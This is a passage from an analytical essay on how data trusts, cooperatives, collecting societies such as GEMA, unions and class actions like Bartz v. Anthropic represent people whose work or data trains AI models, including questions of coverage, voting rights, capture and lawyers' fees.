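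They could also negotiate over how the developer trains the model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Suppose there are 20 parts and 100 members of a trust withdraw. The developer would have to retrain 19.9 models on average if it had scattered their data at random, but only one if it had kept the trust's data together in one part.

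This method can make a model less accurate, because each part contains less data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a language model designed to avoid this problem. Data owners train their own modules and add them to a shared model, and the developer can later remove a module without retraining the rest. A trust would have to get the developer to agree to such an arrangement before training began.

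### Why a developer would negotiate

A developer that can scrape public posts has little reason to pay a trust for them. Scraping also makes it hard to withhold data from developers. In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days, and it later declined to sell the recordings to outside technology companies. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech recognition model Whisper nevertheless lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio that the company had gathered from the internet.

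A developer can also buy data elsewhere. Mehta, Dawande and Mookerjee argue in *Can data cooperatives sustain themselves?* that online data marketplaces can compete effectively with cooperatives. A marketplace can probably supply a buyer more quickly because it doesn't have to ask members to vote on each sale.

Trusts have a better chance with data that developers can't scrape, such as medical records. A trust can then save the developer work as well as threaten to refuse. Suppose a developer needs the records of 10,000 patients and would spend €20 on finding each patient and getting her consent. A trust that already knows its members' wishes might do this for €2 each. The deal would save €180,000, and an equal split would leave the trust with €90,000, or €9 per patient. That is too little to attract many members by itself, but the trustees could accept less money in return for limits on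 how the developer uses the records.

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that data trusts could also help medical research. Patients now often have to decide whether to join a study soon after a frightening diagnosis. With a trust, they could choose a general policy while they were well, and researchers could combine data from studies that currently use incompatible consent forms.

### Data about other people

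The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen raised a more fundamental objection in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that data is valuable mainly for what it reveals about groups of similar people, so one person's consent can affect others who never agreed.

Suppose 500 of a city's 5,000 taxi drivers join a data trust. The trustees sell the members' records to a developer, whose model learns the lowest fare that drivers will accept late at night. A taxi platform uses the model to cut every driver's pay. The trustees may have got a good price for their members, but the other 4,500 drivers lose income and receive nothing. Viljoen concludes that neither paying people for data nor strengthening their individual consent would solve this problem. She wants democratic institutions to weigh the interests of everyone the data affects.

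Some supporters of collective bodies accept much of this argument. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, give the example of someone who uploads her DNA to a genealogy site and exposes information about relatives who never consented. They see this as a reason for groups to decide together. A trust that represented all 5,000 drivers would have good reason to reject the sale, since its own members would bear the losses, but this works only if nearly everyone joins.

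Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a "familial" trust for genetic data. A woman could entrust her genome to trustees who act for her children or other relatives, so that the trust protects people who contributed no data. This arrangement suits families better than taxi drivers. The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019), a note of a workshop on the proposal, explains that a legal trust needs either identified beneficiaries or an exclusively charitable purpose. A drivers' trust for everyone whose pay the data might affect would probably define its beneficiaries too vaguely.

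Delacroix and Lawrence also accept that legislators should set limits for all trusts and might require them to share some health data for the public good. Such limits could prevent the sale of the drivers' records. But this largely concedes Viljoen's point, because elected legislators rather than trustees would protect the people outside the trust.

### Pilots in Britain and a failure in Toronto

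The Open Data Institute ran three pilots with the British government in 2018 and 2019, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy use in the London borough of Greenwich. All three explored how organisations could share data with one another, and none pooled individuals' legal rights. According to the workshop note, agreements between organisations don't need trust law. The note also warns against "trust-washing", or calling schemes trusts when they give the public no real say.

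The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped found, later funded pilots closer to their idea. These dealt with family doctors' records, a study of children born in Scotland, and the Devon town of Brixham. Bargaining with AI developers was not the pilots' main purpose.

The trust proposed in Toronto was much more ambitious. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to fill a waterfront district with sensors and in 2018 proposed a "civic data trust" to control the data they collected. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned that October because Sidewalk Labs wouldn't guarantee that other companies would remove identifying details as soon as they collected data. Sidewalk Labs later acknowledged that its proposal was not a trust in the legal sense. The public agency in charge of the waterfront made the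 company drop the proposal in October 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty.

In this case, the company that wanted the data had designed the trust that would oversee it. The district's future residents hadn't given the trust a mandate and had no trustees of their own to negotiate for them.

### How many data trusts exist

In 2021 the Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* looked for working examples by surveying 45 people, 22 of whom were building or running a data trust or something similar. Seven of the 22 said their projects performed all six functions of a trust, including appointing expert trustees and binding them to act in members' interests.

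None of the seven passed a closer check. One respondent hadn't named the project, two projects hadn't started, two only developed technology for trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a trust. That left Worker Info Exchange, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees with fiduciary duties, and the organisation agreed that it didn't yet meet the definition.

The other results help explain why these bodies had so little bargaining power. Half of the projects had at most 1,000 members, and only a quarter earned any income of their own. The survey was small, and nearly three quarters of the respondents worked in Europe, so it may have missed projects elsewhere. But *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) reports that 16 experts interviewed in late 2024 still considered data cooperatives rare and mostly small.

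### MIDATA and Driver's Seat

MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data, was one of the most developed examples in the 2021 survey. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences created it in 2015. Members pay a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs, but most of its money appears to have come from grants and private investment.

A researcher who wants data from MIDATA needs three kinds of approval. An ethics board reviews the study, and then the members vote on it, with one vote each. Finally, each person decides whether to contribute their own records, and they can withdraw later. This protects individuals well but gives the cooperative little leverage over a buyer, because MIDATA can't promise how many members will take part, even in a study they have approved.

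Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, gave drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft an app that recorded their hours, miles and pay and showed them when and where they earned most. The cooperative also sold combined data to city transport agencies, and these sales were its only revenue in 2021. Drivers held at least 51 percent of its board seats and were entitled to at least 51 percent of the profits.

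Orchi's *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands* reports that the app grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 by the end of 2022. By 2023 the app had tracked over five million trips. Users reported earning 13 percent more on average, but this figure comes from the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative and gives no comparison with drivers who didn't use the app.

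Driver's Seat seems to have stopped operating soon afterwards. The Platform Co-op Directory, in an entry last updated in March 2024, describes the cooperative's work in the past tense and lists funding and competition as difficulties. The entry gives only 10 members, which may be partly because users didn't become members automatically.

*What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) studied six cooperatives and identified four likely reasons why some last and others dissolve: money, local conditions, the benefits they offer members, and their dependence on large technology companies. This dependence made Driver's Seat vulnerable, because its app had to connect to the apps of the companies its members worked for. It also couldn't withhold the drivers' data from Uber, which already had it.

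Pooled data can still be useful as evidence. Calacci and colleagues built a tool called FairFare with a drivers' union in Colorado, where a transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the defeat on lobbyists who could cite the platforms' internal figures. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips, which showed how much of each fare the platform kept. Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024, and the organisers said that FairFare had helped. They had a reason to credit their own project, but the case suggests that a group far too small to bargain over its data may be able to use that data to influence a law.

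None of these trusts and cooperatives is known to have agreed terms with a major AI developer. They have mostly dealt with researchers, hospitals and public agencies, which often need a group's cooperation to get the data.

### The EU's rules for data intermediaries

The Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. It covers services that connect people or companies who hold data with others who want to use it, and it names data cooperatives as one type. Such a service must notify a national authority and run its intermediary business through a separate legal entity. It can't use the data for its own purposes, and if it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. Non-profits that collect donated data for the public good can join a separate voluntary register of "data altruism" organisations.

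These rules help people identify intermediaries they can trust, but they don't give the intermediaries any leverage. A developer has no duty to negotiate with a registered cooperative, and registration doesn't let the cooperative take over its members' GDPR rights. Few organisations have registered.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Act and moving a simpler version of it into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity. The proposal is in the same package as the Digital Omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package's purpose as cutting compliance costs for businesses.

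EU member states agreed on their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, with the Commission taking part. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make AI training easier. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes their position as opening up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy. If the final law makes it easier to train AI on personal data, developers will have less need to negotiate with a data trust.

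The Commission's proposal could also weaken the right of access. It would let a company refuse a request if the person making it abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber lost a similar argument in Amsterdam. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, cites a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the proposal will weaken workers' data rights. If the right of access were weakened, trustees would find it harder to learn what data a developer holds about their members, which they need to know before they can ask for its erasure or negotiate over its use.

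## Who is represented and who is left out

A data trust represents only people who have joined it, but a class action can settle the claims of people who have never heard of it. It helps to use three separate measures to judge how well an intermediary represents a group. Coverage is the share of affected people who fall within its mandate. Voice is who can vote on its decisions or object to them. Match is how closely the result fits the interests of the whole group, including people who said nothing.

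An intermediary can cover many people even if few of them take part in its decisions. SAG-AFTRA's AI rules protect every actor who works under its contract, but fewer than a fifth of eligible members voted on them. Coverage also depends on who is counted. Owners claimed 91 percent of the works in the Anthropic settlement, but the works list had already excluded many of the books that Anthropic pirated.

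| Institution | Coverage | Voice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting society | Members, and also non-members under an extended licence | Full members vote; others may have only delegates or no vote | Best for owners who already earn well, because votes often depend on income |
| Class action | Everyone who fits the court's definition and doesn't leave | Nobody votes; members can object or opt out, and a judge decides | Good if members suffered the same wrong, poor if they want different remedies |
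| Union | Everyone in the bargaining unit, but no freelancers or job applicants outside it | Members elect leaders and usually vote on contracts | Good on shared working conditions, weaker for minorities and future employees |
| Consumer association | All consumers for an injunction; often only those who opt in for compensation | Users have no vote unless they belong to the association | Good for stopping an unlawful practice, less certain where users disagree about what they want |
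| Data trust | Only people who join, so usually very few | Depends on its terms; members of a cooperative vote | Close for members, but a deal can harm people outside |

Match is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what silent members want. The law mostly regulates voice instead, or tests for conflicts of interest that would make a good match unlikely.

### Conflicts within a class

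American courts took the basic rule for class actions from a case about racial segregation. White owners in a Chicago neighbourhood had agreed not to sell or rent to Black people, but the agreement took effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed it. In an earlier lawsuit, both sides told the court that enough owners had signed, but the signers held only about 54 percent. After Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman, bought a house there in 1937, the Illinois courts held that the earlier lawsuit had been a class action, so its result bound everyone in the area.

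The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). It held that owners who wanted to enforce the agreement could not represent owners who wanted to resist it, so the judgment they had obtained could not bind their opponents. Since then, a person formally included in a class has been able to avoid being bound by a judgment if nobody adequately represented her.

In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), twenty asbestos companies wanted a single settlement with people who were already ill and people who had breathed asbestos but were still healthy. Those who were ill needed generous payments at once, while those who were healthy needed the money to last for decades and keep pace with inflation. The same named plaintiffs represented both groups. The Supreme Court rejected the settlement because it gave "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" to such different groups. Lawyers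 can often solve this by dividing a class into subclasses, each with its own named plaintiffs and lawyers.

A class action on behalf of everyone whose writing trained a model might need subclasses, because the members may want different things. A novelist may want the developer to stop using her books, while a scientist may be glad that a chatbot spreads her findings.

The authors' class against Anthropic had no subclasses. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), all its representatives were authors or their companies, although publishers owned many of the rights. Judge Alsup thought authors and publishers shared the interest that mattered, protecting their copyrights against unauthorised copying. He considered how they divided the money mostly a side issue, and expected any serious conflict to surface through claims and objections.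 A conflict did surface when some publishers claimed their authors' shares. Alsup was probably still right that this conflict didn't affect the size of the settlement, since authors and publishers both wanted as much per book as possible.

### What a union owes to workers who lose the vote

A union that has the exclusive right to bargain for a workplace owes everyone in it a duty of fair representation. The Supreme Court established the duty in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944). A union of railway firemen had barred Black workers from membership and then negotiated a contract designed to push them out of their jobs. The Court held that the union had to represent all firemen without hostile discrimination, whether or not it admitted them as members.

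A union can make a poor bargain without breaching its duty of fair representation. Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), it breaches the duty only by acting arbitrarily, discriminating or acting in bad faith. In 1991 the Supreme Court applied this test to a pilots' union that had ended a strike at Continental Airlines on terms some pilots considered worse than surrender. The Court ruled for the union because the deal was not irrational when it was made. Under this standard, the WGA could lawfully put its health fund ahead of stronger AI rules, even if younger writers would have preferred the opposite.

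### Who votes at GEMA

EU law gives every member of a collecting society the right to take part and vote in the general assembly, which decides how the society distributes its income (Directive 2014/26/EU). Different categories of members must have fair and balanced representation. But national governments may let a society restrict votes according to how long people have been members and how much they earn from it, provided the restrictions are fair and proportionate.

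GEMA is an example of how much those exceptions allow. Its statutes divide the people who sign up into full and associate members (GEMA, 2024). Only full members count as members under German association law and the Collecting Societies Act, so an associate assigns her rights to GEMA without legally becoming a member.

A composer or lyricist can become a full member of GEMA after five years as an associate. They must also have earned €30,000 from GEMA over five consecutive years, with at least €1,800 a year in four consecutive years. A publisher needs €75,000. These thresholds are a third lower for people who earn most from performances of classical music. Each full member has one vote, and publishers in the same corporate group have at most 20 votes between them.

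GEMA's associates elect up to 64 delegates every three years. The delegates can propose motions and vote in the assembly but can't stand for the supervisory board. GEMA's *Wir sind Eure Delegierten* says that the delegates represent about 85,000 associates, or about one delegate for every 1,300.

Around 2010, roughly 3,400 of GEMA's 64,000 members, or 5 percent, had full votes, and they received roughly two thirds of the money it paid to members. Total membership has since risen to 103,094, according to GEMA's *Year 2025*, and newcomers normally begin as associates. If there are still at least 3,400 full members, the 64 delegates hold less than 2 percent of the possible votes, though their share of the votes cast is larger when many full members don't vote. Women seem to have particularly little say, since GEMA's 2024 figures appear to put them at 16 percent of associates but only 8 percent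 of full members.

Full members can also take part more easily. German law required societies to offer online voting and wider use of proxies, as GEMA (2016) explained to members while preparing to change its rules. A full member can now attend the assembly online or send a representative. But an associate songwriter can only send a representative to the meeting that elects the delegates if a severe disability prevents her from attending.

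There is a reasonable argument for giving successful songwriters more votes, though it is weaker for AI licences than for radio fees. Successful songwriters depend on GEMA for their living, whereas someone who earns €20 a year has little reason to study its rules and might vote for whatever would raise her own payment. But an AI developer may copy every song in its dataset once, whether the song earned €10 or €10 million, and an unknown composer may lose her first commissions to a music generator.

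GEMA's associates have little influence over the price of an AI licence or how the fee is divided. The supervisory board sets the tariffs, and its 15 seats go to six composers, five publishers and four lyricists, all of them full members. Composers, lyricists and publishers vote separately on changes to the distribution plan, and a change needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so publishers could block one that every composer supported.

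Because votes depend on income, a change in how GEMA distributes money can also change who votes on later changes. In 2025, GEMA proposed replacing its special funding for classical music. Akademie der Künste (2025), the arts academy in Berlin, objected that young classical composers would have almost no chance of becoming full members and so gaining a vote. Helms and Meurer (2025), in *Vorbereitungsphase und Anregungen für eine solidarische und pragmatische Umsetzung der GEMA-Reform*, report that two of the three professional groups rejected the proposal that May. A later assembly approved a reform that, according to Eventbook's *GEMA reform*, should give more to emerging artists but could give less to established musicians in jazz, classical and avant-garde music. GEMA groups its voters by profession rather than genre, so the separate votes protected classical composers only while they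 had allies.

Voting rights differ at other societies. VG Musikedition's *Transparenzbericht 2025* reports that 459 of the German sheet music society's 2,219 members, or 21 percent, were full members. In Austria, people who are not full members of the composers' society AKM also have delegates, but these can vote on only some matters, according to AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026). GVL, which represents performers and record producers in Germany, lets everyone vote for delegates. Its *Delegate elections 2025* describes a four-day online election open to about 180,000 people. A session violinist has the same vote as a star, but neither votes directly on how GVL divides its money.

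### The collecting society that a class action nearly created

In 2008 American authors and publishers tried to create something like GEMA for books through a class action. Google had been scanning books from research libraries without asking the copyright owners, and eventually scanned more than 12 million. It let people search the books and see short extracts. The authors and publishers sued in 2005. Their settlement with Google, amended in 2009, covered far more than search.

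Under the proposed Google Books settlement, Google could have sold whole out-of-print books online unless the owner told it to stop, but it would have needed permission in advance to display books still in print. Owners would have received 63 percent of the revenue, plus at least $60 for each book Google had already scanned. A new Book Rights Registry would have looked for owners and paid them. Its board would have had equal numbers of author and publisher representatives, and an independent fiduciary would have made some decisions about books that nobody claimed. The Registry would have been a collecting society with a mandate from every owner in the class who had not opted out.

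Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement in *The Authors Guild et al v Google Inc* in March 2011 (Chin, 2011). He accepted that the publicity was adequate, since owners and their associations had received more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. But about 6,800 class members had opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court opposed the deal. By comparison, 350 class members validly opted out of the Anthropic settlement.

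Academic authors objected that their goals differed from those of the people who had negotiated for them. Their main spokesperson, the law professor Pamela Samuelson, argued that scholars want as many people as possible to read their work, while the Authors Guild and the publishers' association wanted to maximise profits. Under the settlement, Google would have sold books whose copyright owners nobody could find. Many academics would have preferred free access to these books.

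Foreign authors had trouble finding out whether they were in the class. The amended settlement covered books published in Britain, Canada or Australia and other foreign books registered in the United States. But the Copyright Office's online directory did not include registrations from before 1978. For a long time, a German author who wanted to check an earlier registration had to search the records in Washington or pay the office $330 to do it. The German collecting society VG Wort, which represented about 380,000 authors, opposed the settlement, as did the French and German governments.

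The owners of unclaimed books had the least say. A Texan woman told Chin about a memoir her late grandfather had self-published. Google would probably have treated it as an orphan, a book with no traceable owner, although his three daughters owned the copyright. Chin observed that the parties had little incentive to find such owners, because Google could sell the books of those who did not come forward.

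The plaintiffs answered that every class action has many silent members. Chin replied that silent members normally lose only a claim for past harm, but here they would have given Google a licence to use their books in future. He thought Congress rather than a court should decide who looks after orphan books, and he worried that Google would gain a near-monopoly over them. He urged the parties to try an opt-in settlement instead.

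Commentators disagree about how much the failures of representation mattered to Judge Chin's decision. WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement* treats them as one of his two main concerns. Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin’s Opinion* (2011) argues that only the release of future claims decided the case. Chin found that the plaintiffs had not adequately represented some members, but he did so while discussing why a class action could not create an opt-out licence. On either reading, a developer would struggle to use an American class settlement to obtain such a licence for training future models. The Anthropic settlement avoided this problem by releasing only claims about past conduct.

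After the rejection, the publishers settled with Google separately in 2012. In 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning and extracts were fair use, and an appeals court agreed two years later, so the authors received nothing from the lawsuit. They kept the right to decide whether anyone could sell their books online, which some of them valued more than $60.

### What silence should mean

Opt-in has the clearer moral justification, since everyone it binds has agreed. People also refuse for reasons an intermediary can't guess. A nature writer who objected to the Google settlement feared that someone would use her books to vilify the animals she had spent her life defending, and no share of the revenue would have addressed that fear. An intermediary that has to recruit members must explain itself to them, and they can leave if it disappoints them.

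Hardly anyone joins opt-in cases. In 2007 the British consumer association Which? sued the retailer JJB Sports over price-fixing of football shirts. Hundreds of thousands of people may have had claims, but only about 130 joined at first. Those who join may also be better informed or angrier than the rest, so a small opt-in group can be unrepresentative of everyone affected, even though each member consented.

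Supporters of opt-out can reply that silence is not a refusal either. Lawenda's figures on website settings show that few people change a default, whatever it is. Someone has to decide what happens to the majority who don't respond, and under an opt-in rule they usually get nothing.

Suppose an AI developer offers a deal to 100,000 people, of whom 90,000 would want it and 10,000 would not. Under opt-in, 3,000 of the willing people join and the other 87,000 miss out. Under opt-out, 1,000 of the unwilling people leave and the other 9,000 stay bound. Opt-in is then better only if binding an unwilling person is more than about 9.7 times as bad as leaving out a willing one.

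That seems far-fetched if the deal pays each person $30 for a past wrong. Few opponents of the deal would have sued alone, so they lose almost nothing. But it's quite plausible if the deal licenses a writer's life's work to train future models, particularly as she can't withdraw her books from a model once the developer has trained it. This supports Chin's distinction between past claims and future uses, and makes an extended licence harder to justify than a settlement of past claims.

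An opt-out claim doesn't guarantee a good result for the people it covers. Britain introduced opt-out claims partly because so few consumers had joined the football shirt case. A later claim against Mastercard over its card fees covered about 44 million people. The person who brought it first valued it at £14 billion, but settled it in 2025 for £200 million. Almost none of the people covered had any part in that decision, and the judges who approved the settlement had to weigh the risk of losing the case for them.

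### People with nothing to bargain with

Even a perfect opt-out rule covers only people with a claim that an intermediary can pursue. Many people affected by AI have no copyright, job or contract to bargain with.

A person described in data usually has no copyright in the description. If a developer pays for a biography, the biographer and publisher share the money, and the book's subject has no say in the licence. European data protection law gives living people some rights over what companies hold about them, but people can't use these rights if they don't know a training dataset mentions them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so class actions such as the one against Clearview have depended on narrower laws.

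People harmed by someone else's use of AI are in a similar position. A father might send his savings to a fraudster who imitates his daughter's voice with an AI system he has never used. A class action for such victims would be difficult because the calls, the losses and perhaps the systems would differ. A consumer association might seek an injunction if the developer had broken a specific duty, but this would not return the father's money. The law would have to make developers responsible for at least some misuse of their systems before anyone could bargain for him.

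Speakers of small languages can hold copyright in their own books and recordings, but nobody owns the language, so Te Hiku Media could withhold only its own recordings of Māori. Developers have few substitutes for a small community's data, which should give the community leverage, but a language with 50,000 speakers brings in so little revenue that a developer may prefer to serve it badly or not at all. The community can then suffer from poor translations and have nothing to offer that would persuade the developer to improve them. A tribal authority or public language commission could negotiate with a better mandate than a group of copyright owners, because it can speak for people who have published nothing.

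Future people can't join an intermediary, opt out of a settlement or vote on a contract, and those who bargain now may gain from terms that leave future people worse off. For example, Politico agreed to try to make AI-related cuts by not replacing people who leave. This protected the journalists already in the union but left fewer openings for students who might have applied for those jobs and had no vote on the agreement.

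American law has dealt with a simpler version of this problem since asbestos companies, including those in *Amchem*, began to run out of money. Under a 1994 amendment to the bankruptcy code, a court can shield an asbestos company from future claims only after appointing a representative for people who have not yet made them. The representative can negotiate because doctors and statisticians can estimate how many people will fall ill and what their care will cost. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of how today's AI systems will harm people born in 2050. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to look after the interests of people not yet born, but the commissioner advises and reviews public bodies and can't make a private company negotiate.

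## How an intermediary comes to serve someone else

An intermediary can have a mandate from everyone affected and still put other interests first. This is capture, and it can happen in four ways:

1. Leaders protect their own positions.
2. Lawyers or funders prefer the outcome that pays them best.
3. The largest members shape the rules in their own favour.
4. The opponent gains influence by offering money or access.

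An intermediary has been captured only if it could have got more for its members and some other interest gave it a reason not to try. A disappointing deal doesn't prove capture, because an honest intermediary with little leverage will also do badly.

### How leaders gain control

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation drifts towards oligarchy, or rule by a few. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, whose commitment to democracy should have made it one of the least likely to do so. Thousands of members can't run a negotiation together, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials acquire skills that members lack, and they control the funds, the newspaper and the agenda of meetings. Most members stop paying attention. Because the officials' salaries depend on the organisation, they become reluctant to risk its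 survival in a serious conflict.

Michels called this an iron law, but there are exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and incumbents often lost. They attributed this to unusual conditions, such as printers spending much of their free time together and union officers earning little more than members. Most people with claims against AI developers have never met each other, so their intermediaries are probably closer to what Michels described.

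### Why a lawyer may settle too early

Suppose a class lawyer gets 25 percent of whatever she wins. The developer offers $100 million. She could instead go to trial, with a 50 percent chance of winning $300 million, but this would cost her another $15 million, mostly in unreimbursed working time.

| | Settle now | Go to trial (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Total recovery | $100 million | $150 million |
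| Class members' share | $75 million | $112.5 million |
| Lawyer's fee | $25 million | $37.5 million |
| Lawyer's extra costs | None | $15 million |
| Lawyer's gain | $25 million | $22.5 million |

The lawyer settles, although the members would get $37.5 million more on average from a trial. She would choose a trial only if she expected it to bring in more than $160 million, while the members would gain on average from any trial expected to bring in more than $100 million.

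A lower fee doesn't necessarily help the members. If the lawyer got 40 percent, she would gain $40 million by settling and $45 million on average by going to trial, so she would choose trial. The members would then get $90 million on average, more than the $75 million they get when a lawyer who gets 25 percent settles.

Investors who fund lawsuits have similar conflicts, but they don't always want to settle early. In the British claim against Mastercard, the funder Innsworth opposed the £200 million settlement because it thought the amount was too low.

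### Deals that suit both the lawyers and the defendant

A defendant that faces several class actions over the same conduct can look for the lawyers who will accept the least, a practice known as a reverse auction. Suppose two law firms bring competing cases against an AI developer, and the stronger firm wants $80 million. The weaker firm knows it will earn nothing if its rival settles first, so it accepts $20 million and a $5 million fee. If a judge approves the deal, it binds the whole class and ends the stronger firm's case. Judge Posner warned of this in the tax-loan case.

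Under a clear-sailing clause, the defendant promises not to challenge the lawyers' fee up to an agreed amount. The defendant cares about the total it pays, not how the lawyers and the class divide it, so it may offer a generous fee in return for a cheap settlement. In a settlement over Bluetooth headsets, the lawyers would have received up to $800,000 and charities $100,000, while class members would have received no money. A federal appeals court overturned approval of the settlement in 2011 and told judges to treat such clauses as a warning sign.

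Payments to third parties, which lawyers call *cy pres* awards, make sense when each person's share is only a few cents and would cost more than that to send. But they let lawyers claim a percentage of money that their clients never receive. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a privacy case on behalf of about 129 million people. All the money left after fees and costs would have gone to six universities and non-profits, some of which Google already supported. The US Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 because it doubted that the plaintiffs had a right to sue. Google later agreed to a new $23 million settlement that paid the class members who filed claims.

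### The lawyers' fees in the Anthropic case

The authors' settlement with Anthropic had no clear-sailing clause, and only money left over after payments to owners could go to a third party. The dispute was about which lawyers should be paid and how much.

Judge Alsup appointed Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser to represent the class. In December 2025 they asked for a fifth of the $1.5 billion fund in fees. A quarter of that fee would go to three firms he had not appointed: Cowan DeBaets, which had advised the authors, and Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which worked with publishers.

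| Request or award | Amount | Share of the fund | Multiple of the lawyers' normal hourly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 request, appointed firms | $225 million | 15% | About 8 |
| December 2025 request, other firms | $75 million | 5% | About 11, 14 and 96 |
| March 2026 request, appointed firms only | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.92 |
| July 2026 award, appointed firms only | $101.6 million | 6.8% | 3.75 |

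At a multiple of 96, a firm would receive $96,000 for work it normally bills at $1,000.

Shortly before he left the bench, Alsup set out his objections in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge’s Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025). He had warned in September that lawyers he hadn't appointed would probably get nothing from the fund. Anthropic could cancel the settlement if too many owners left the class, and he saw "a genuine danger" that the appointed lawyers had promised the other firms inflated fees for persuading publishers and authors to stay. He also worried that the firms might pass some of the money to particular publishers, giving them more than other members.

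He gave the firms one week to disclose every agreement or proposal to share fees, and any arrangement that would give some class members more than others. He also recommended giving owners more time to leave the class after they saw the firms' answers.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, class counsel's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees* (2026) reported that every firm denied having agreed to share fees with any class member, and that the firms' only agreements were about fees for work on this case. The court extended the deadline for leaving the class, and class counsel dropped their request for the other firms' fees. If true, the firms' answers ruled out the secret payments that Alsup feared. They didn't fully answer his first concern, because a firm that shared nothing could still have earned its fee by persuading publishers to stay in the class.

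The other firms did some useful work. Alsup himself had added publishers to the class, and the appointed lawyers brought in two firms to represent them. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* in Bartz v. Anthropic (2026), these firms helped publishers supply contact details for more than 750,000 authors and other possible owners. Alsup thought the appointed lawyers should have done this work themselves. He also believed Cowan DeBaets had entered the case only in September 2025, but class counsel pointed out that the court had admitted one of the firm's partners a year earlier.

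In her final decision in July 2026, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that even the reduced request would have given the lawyers a windfall. She started instead from their normal bill of $27.1 million, which covered about 34,400 hours, including work still to come. She multiplied it by 3.75 because they had taken a serious risk and won a great deal for the class. She awarded the other firms no fees and refused to reimburse $340,000 they had contributed to the costs.

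She also cut the awards for the three named plaintiffs to $15,000 each, from the $50,000 each that the lawyers had requested. Large awards can weaken a named plaintiff's loyalty to the class, because someone who will collect $50,000 if a settlement goes through has less reason to care whether other members get $2,000 or $3,000.

The lawyers had argued that a percentage fee gives them a reason to seek more for the class. Their original complaint covered a much smaller collection of pirated books, and they discovered the full extent of the piracy only after asking the court several times to make Anthropic hand over evidence. Martínez-Olguín replied that any adequate class lawyer should do this. The lawyers have a point about incentives, since a lawyer who expects to be paid a multiple of her hourly fees gains little by rejecting $750 million in the hope of $1.5 billion. But the fee award came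 to about $2,950 an hour, so it probably won't discourage firms from bringing similar cases.

Authors benefited from the lower fee, which left about $441 more than the original request would have for each of the 449,731 works that owners had finally claimed. Anthropic had also objected to the fees. Lidgett (2025) reports in *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says* that the company saw "scant justification" for the other firms' share. A lower fee did not save Anthropic money, because the difference stayed in the fund. Class counsel suspected that the company wanted to discourage good lawyers from suing it again. Even if they were right, Anthropic's self-interest helped the authors here.

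The three firms that got nothing have appealed. Cader (2026) notes in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* that Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak said they would focus on fees but worded their notice as an appeal against the whole judgment. Class counsel's *Status Report* in Bartz v. Anthropic (2026) treats both appeals as concerning only fees. Under the settlement, such appeals can't delay payments to owners, so the firms couldn't use a delay to get a better offer for themselves.

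### Publishers' shares at VG Wort

The German collecting society VG Wort distributes fees for copying, including levies that manufacturers pay on devices such as photocopiers. For decades it gave publishers a fixed share, typically half for academic works. Martin Vogel, a copyright lawyer and academic author, sued because this reduced his payments.

In April 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled in his favour. The law entitled authors to these payments, so VG Wort could pay publishers only if authors had validly transferred their claims to them. VG Wort had to reclaim several years of payments from publishers. Later that year, a Berlin court applied similar reasoning to GEMA.

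The publishers then regained much of their share through legislation. A 2019 EU directive allowed member states to give publishers a share of such payments, and Germany did so in 2021. If an academic article earned €1,000 after costs, the author would have received €500 under the old rule and €1,000 after the court's ruling. She now gets at least €667, unless the society sets a different split.

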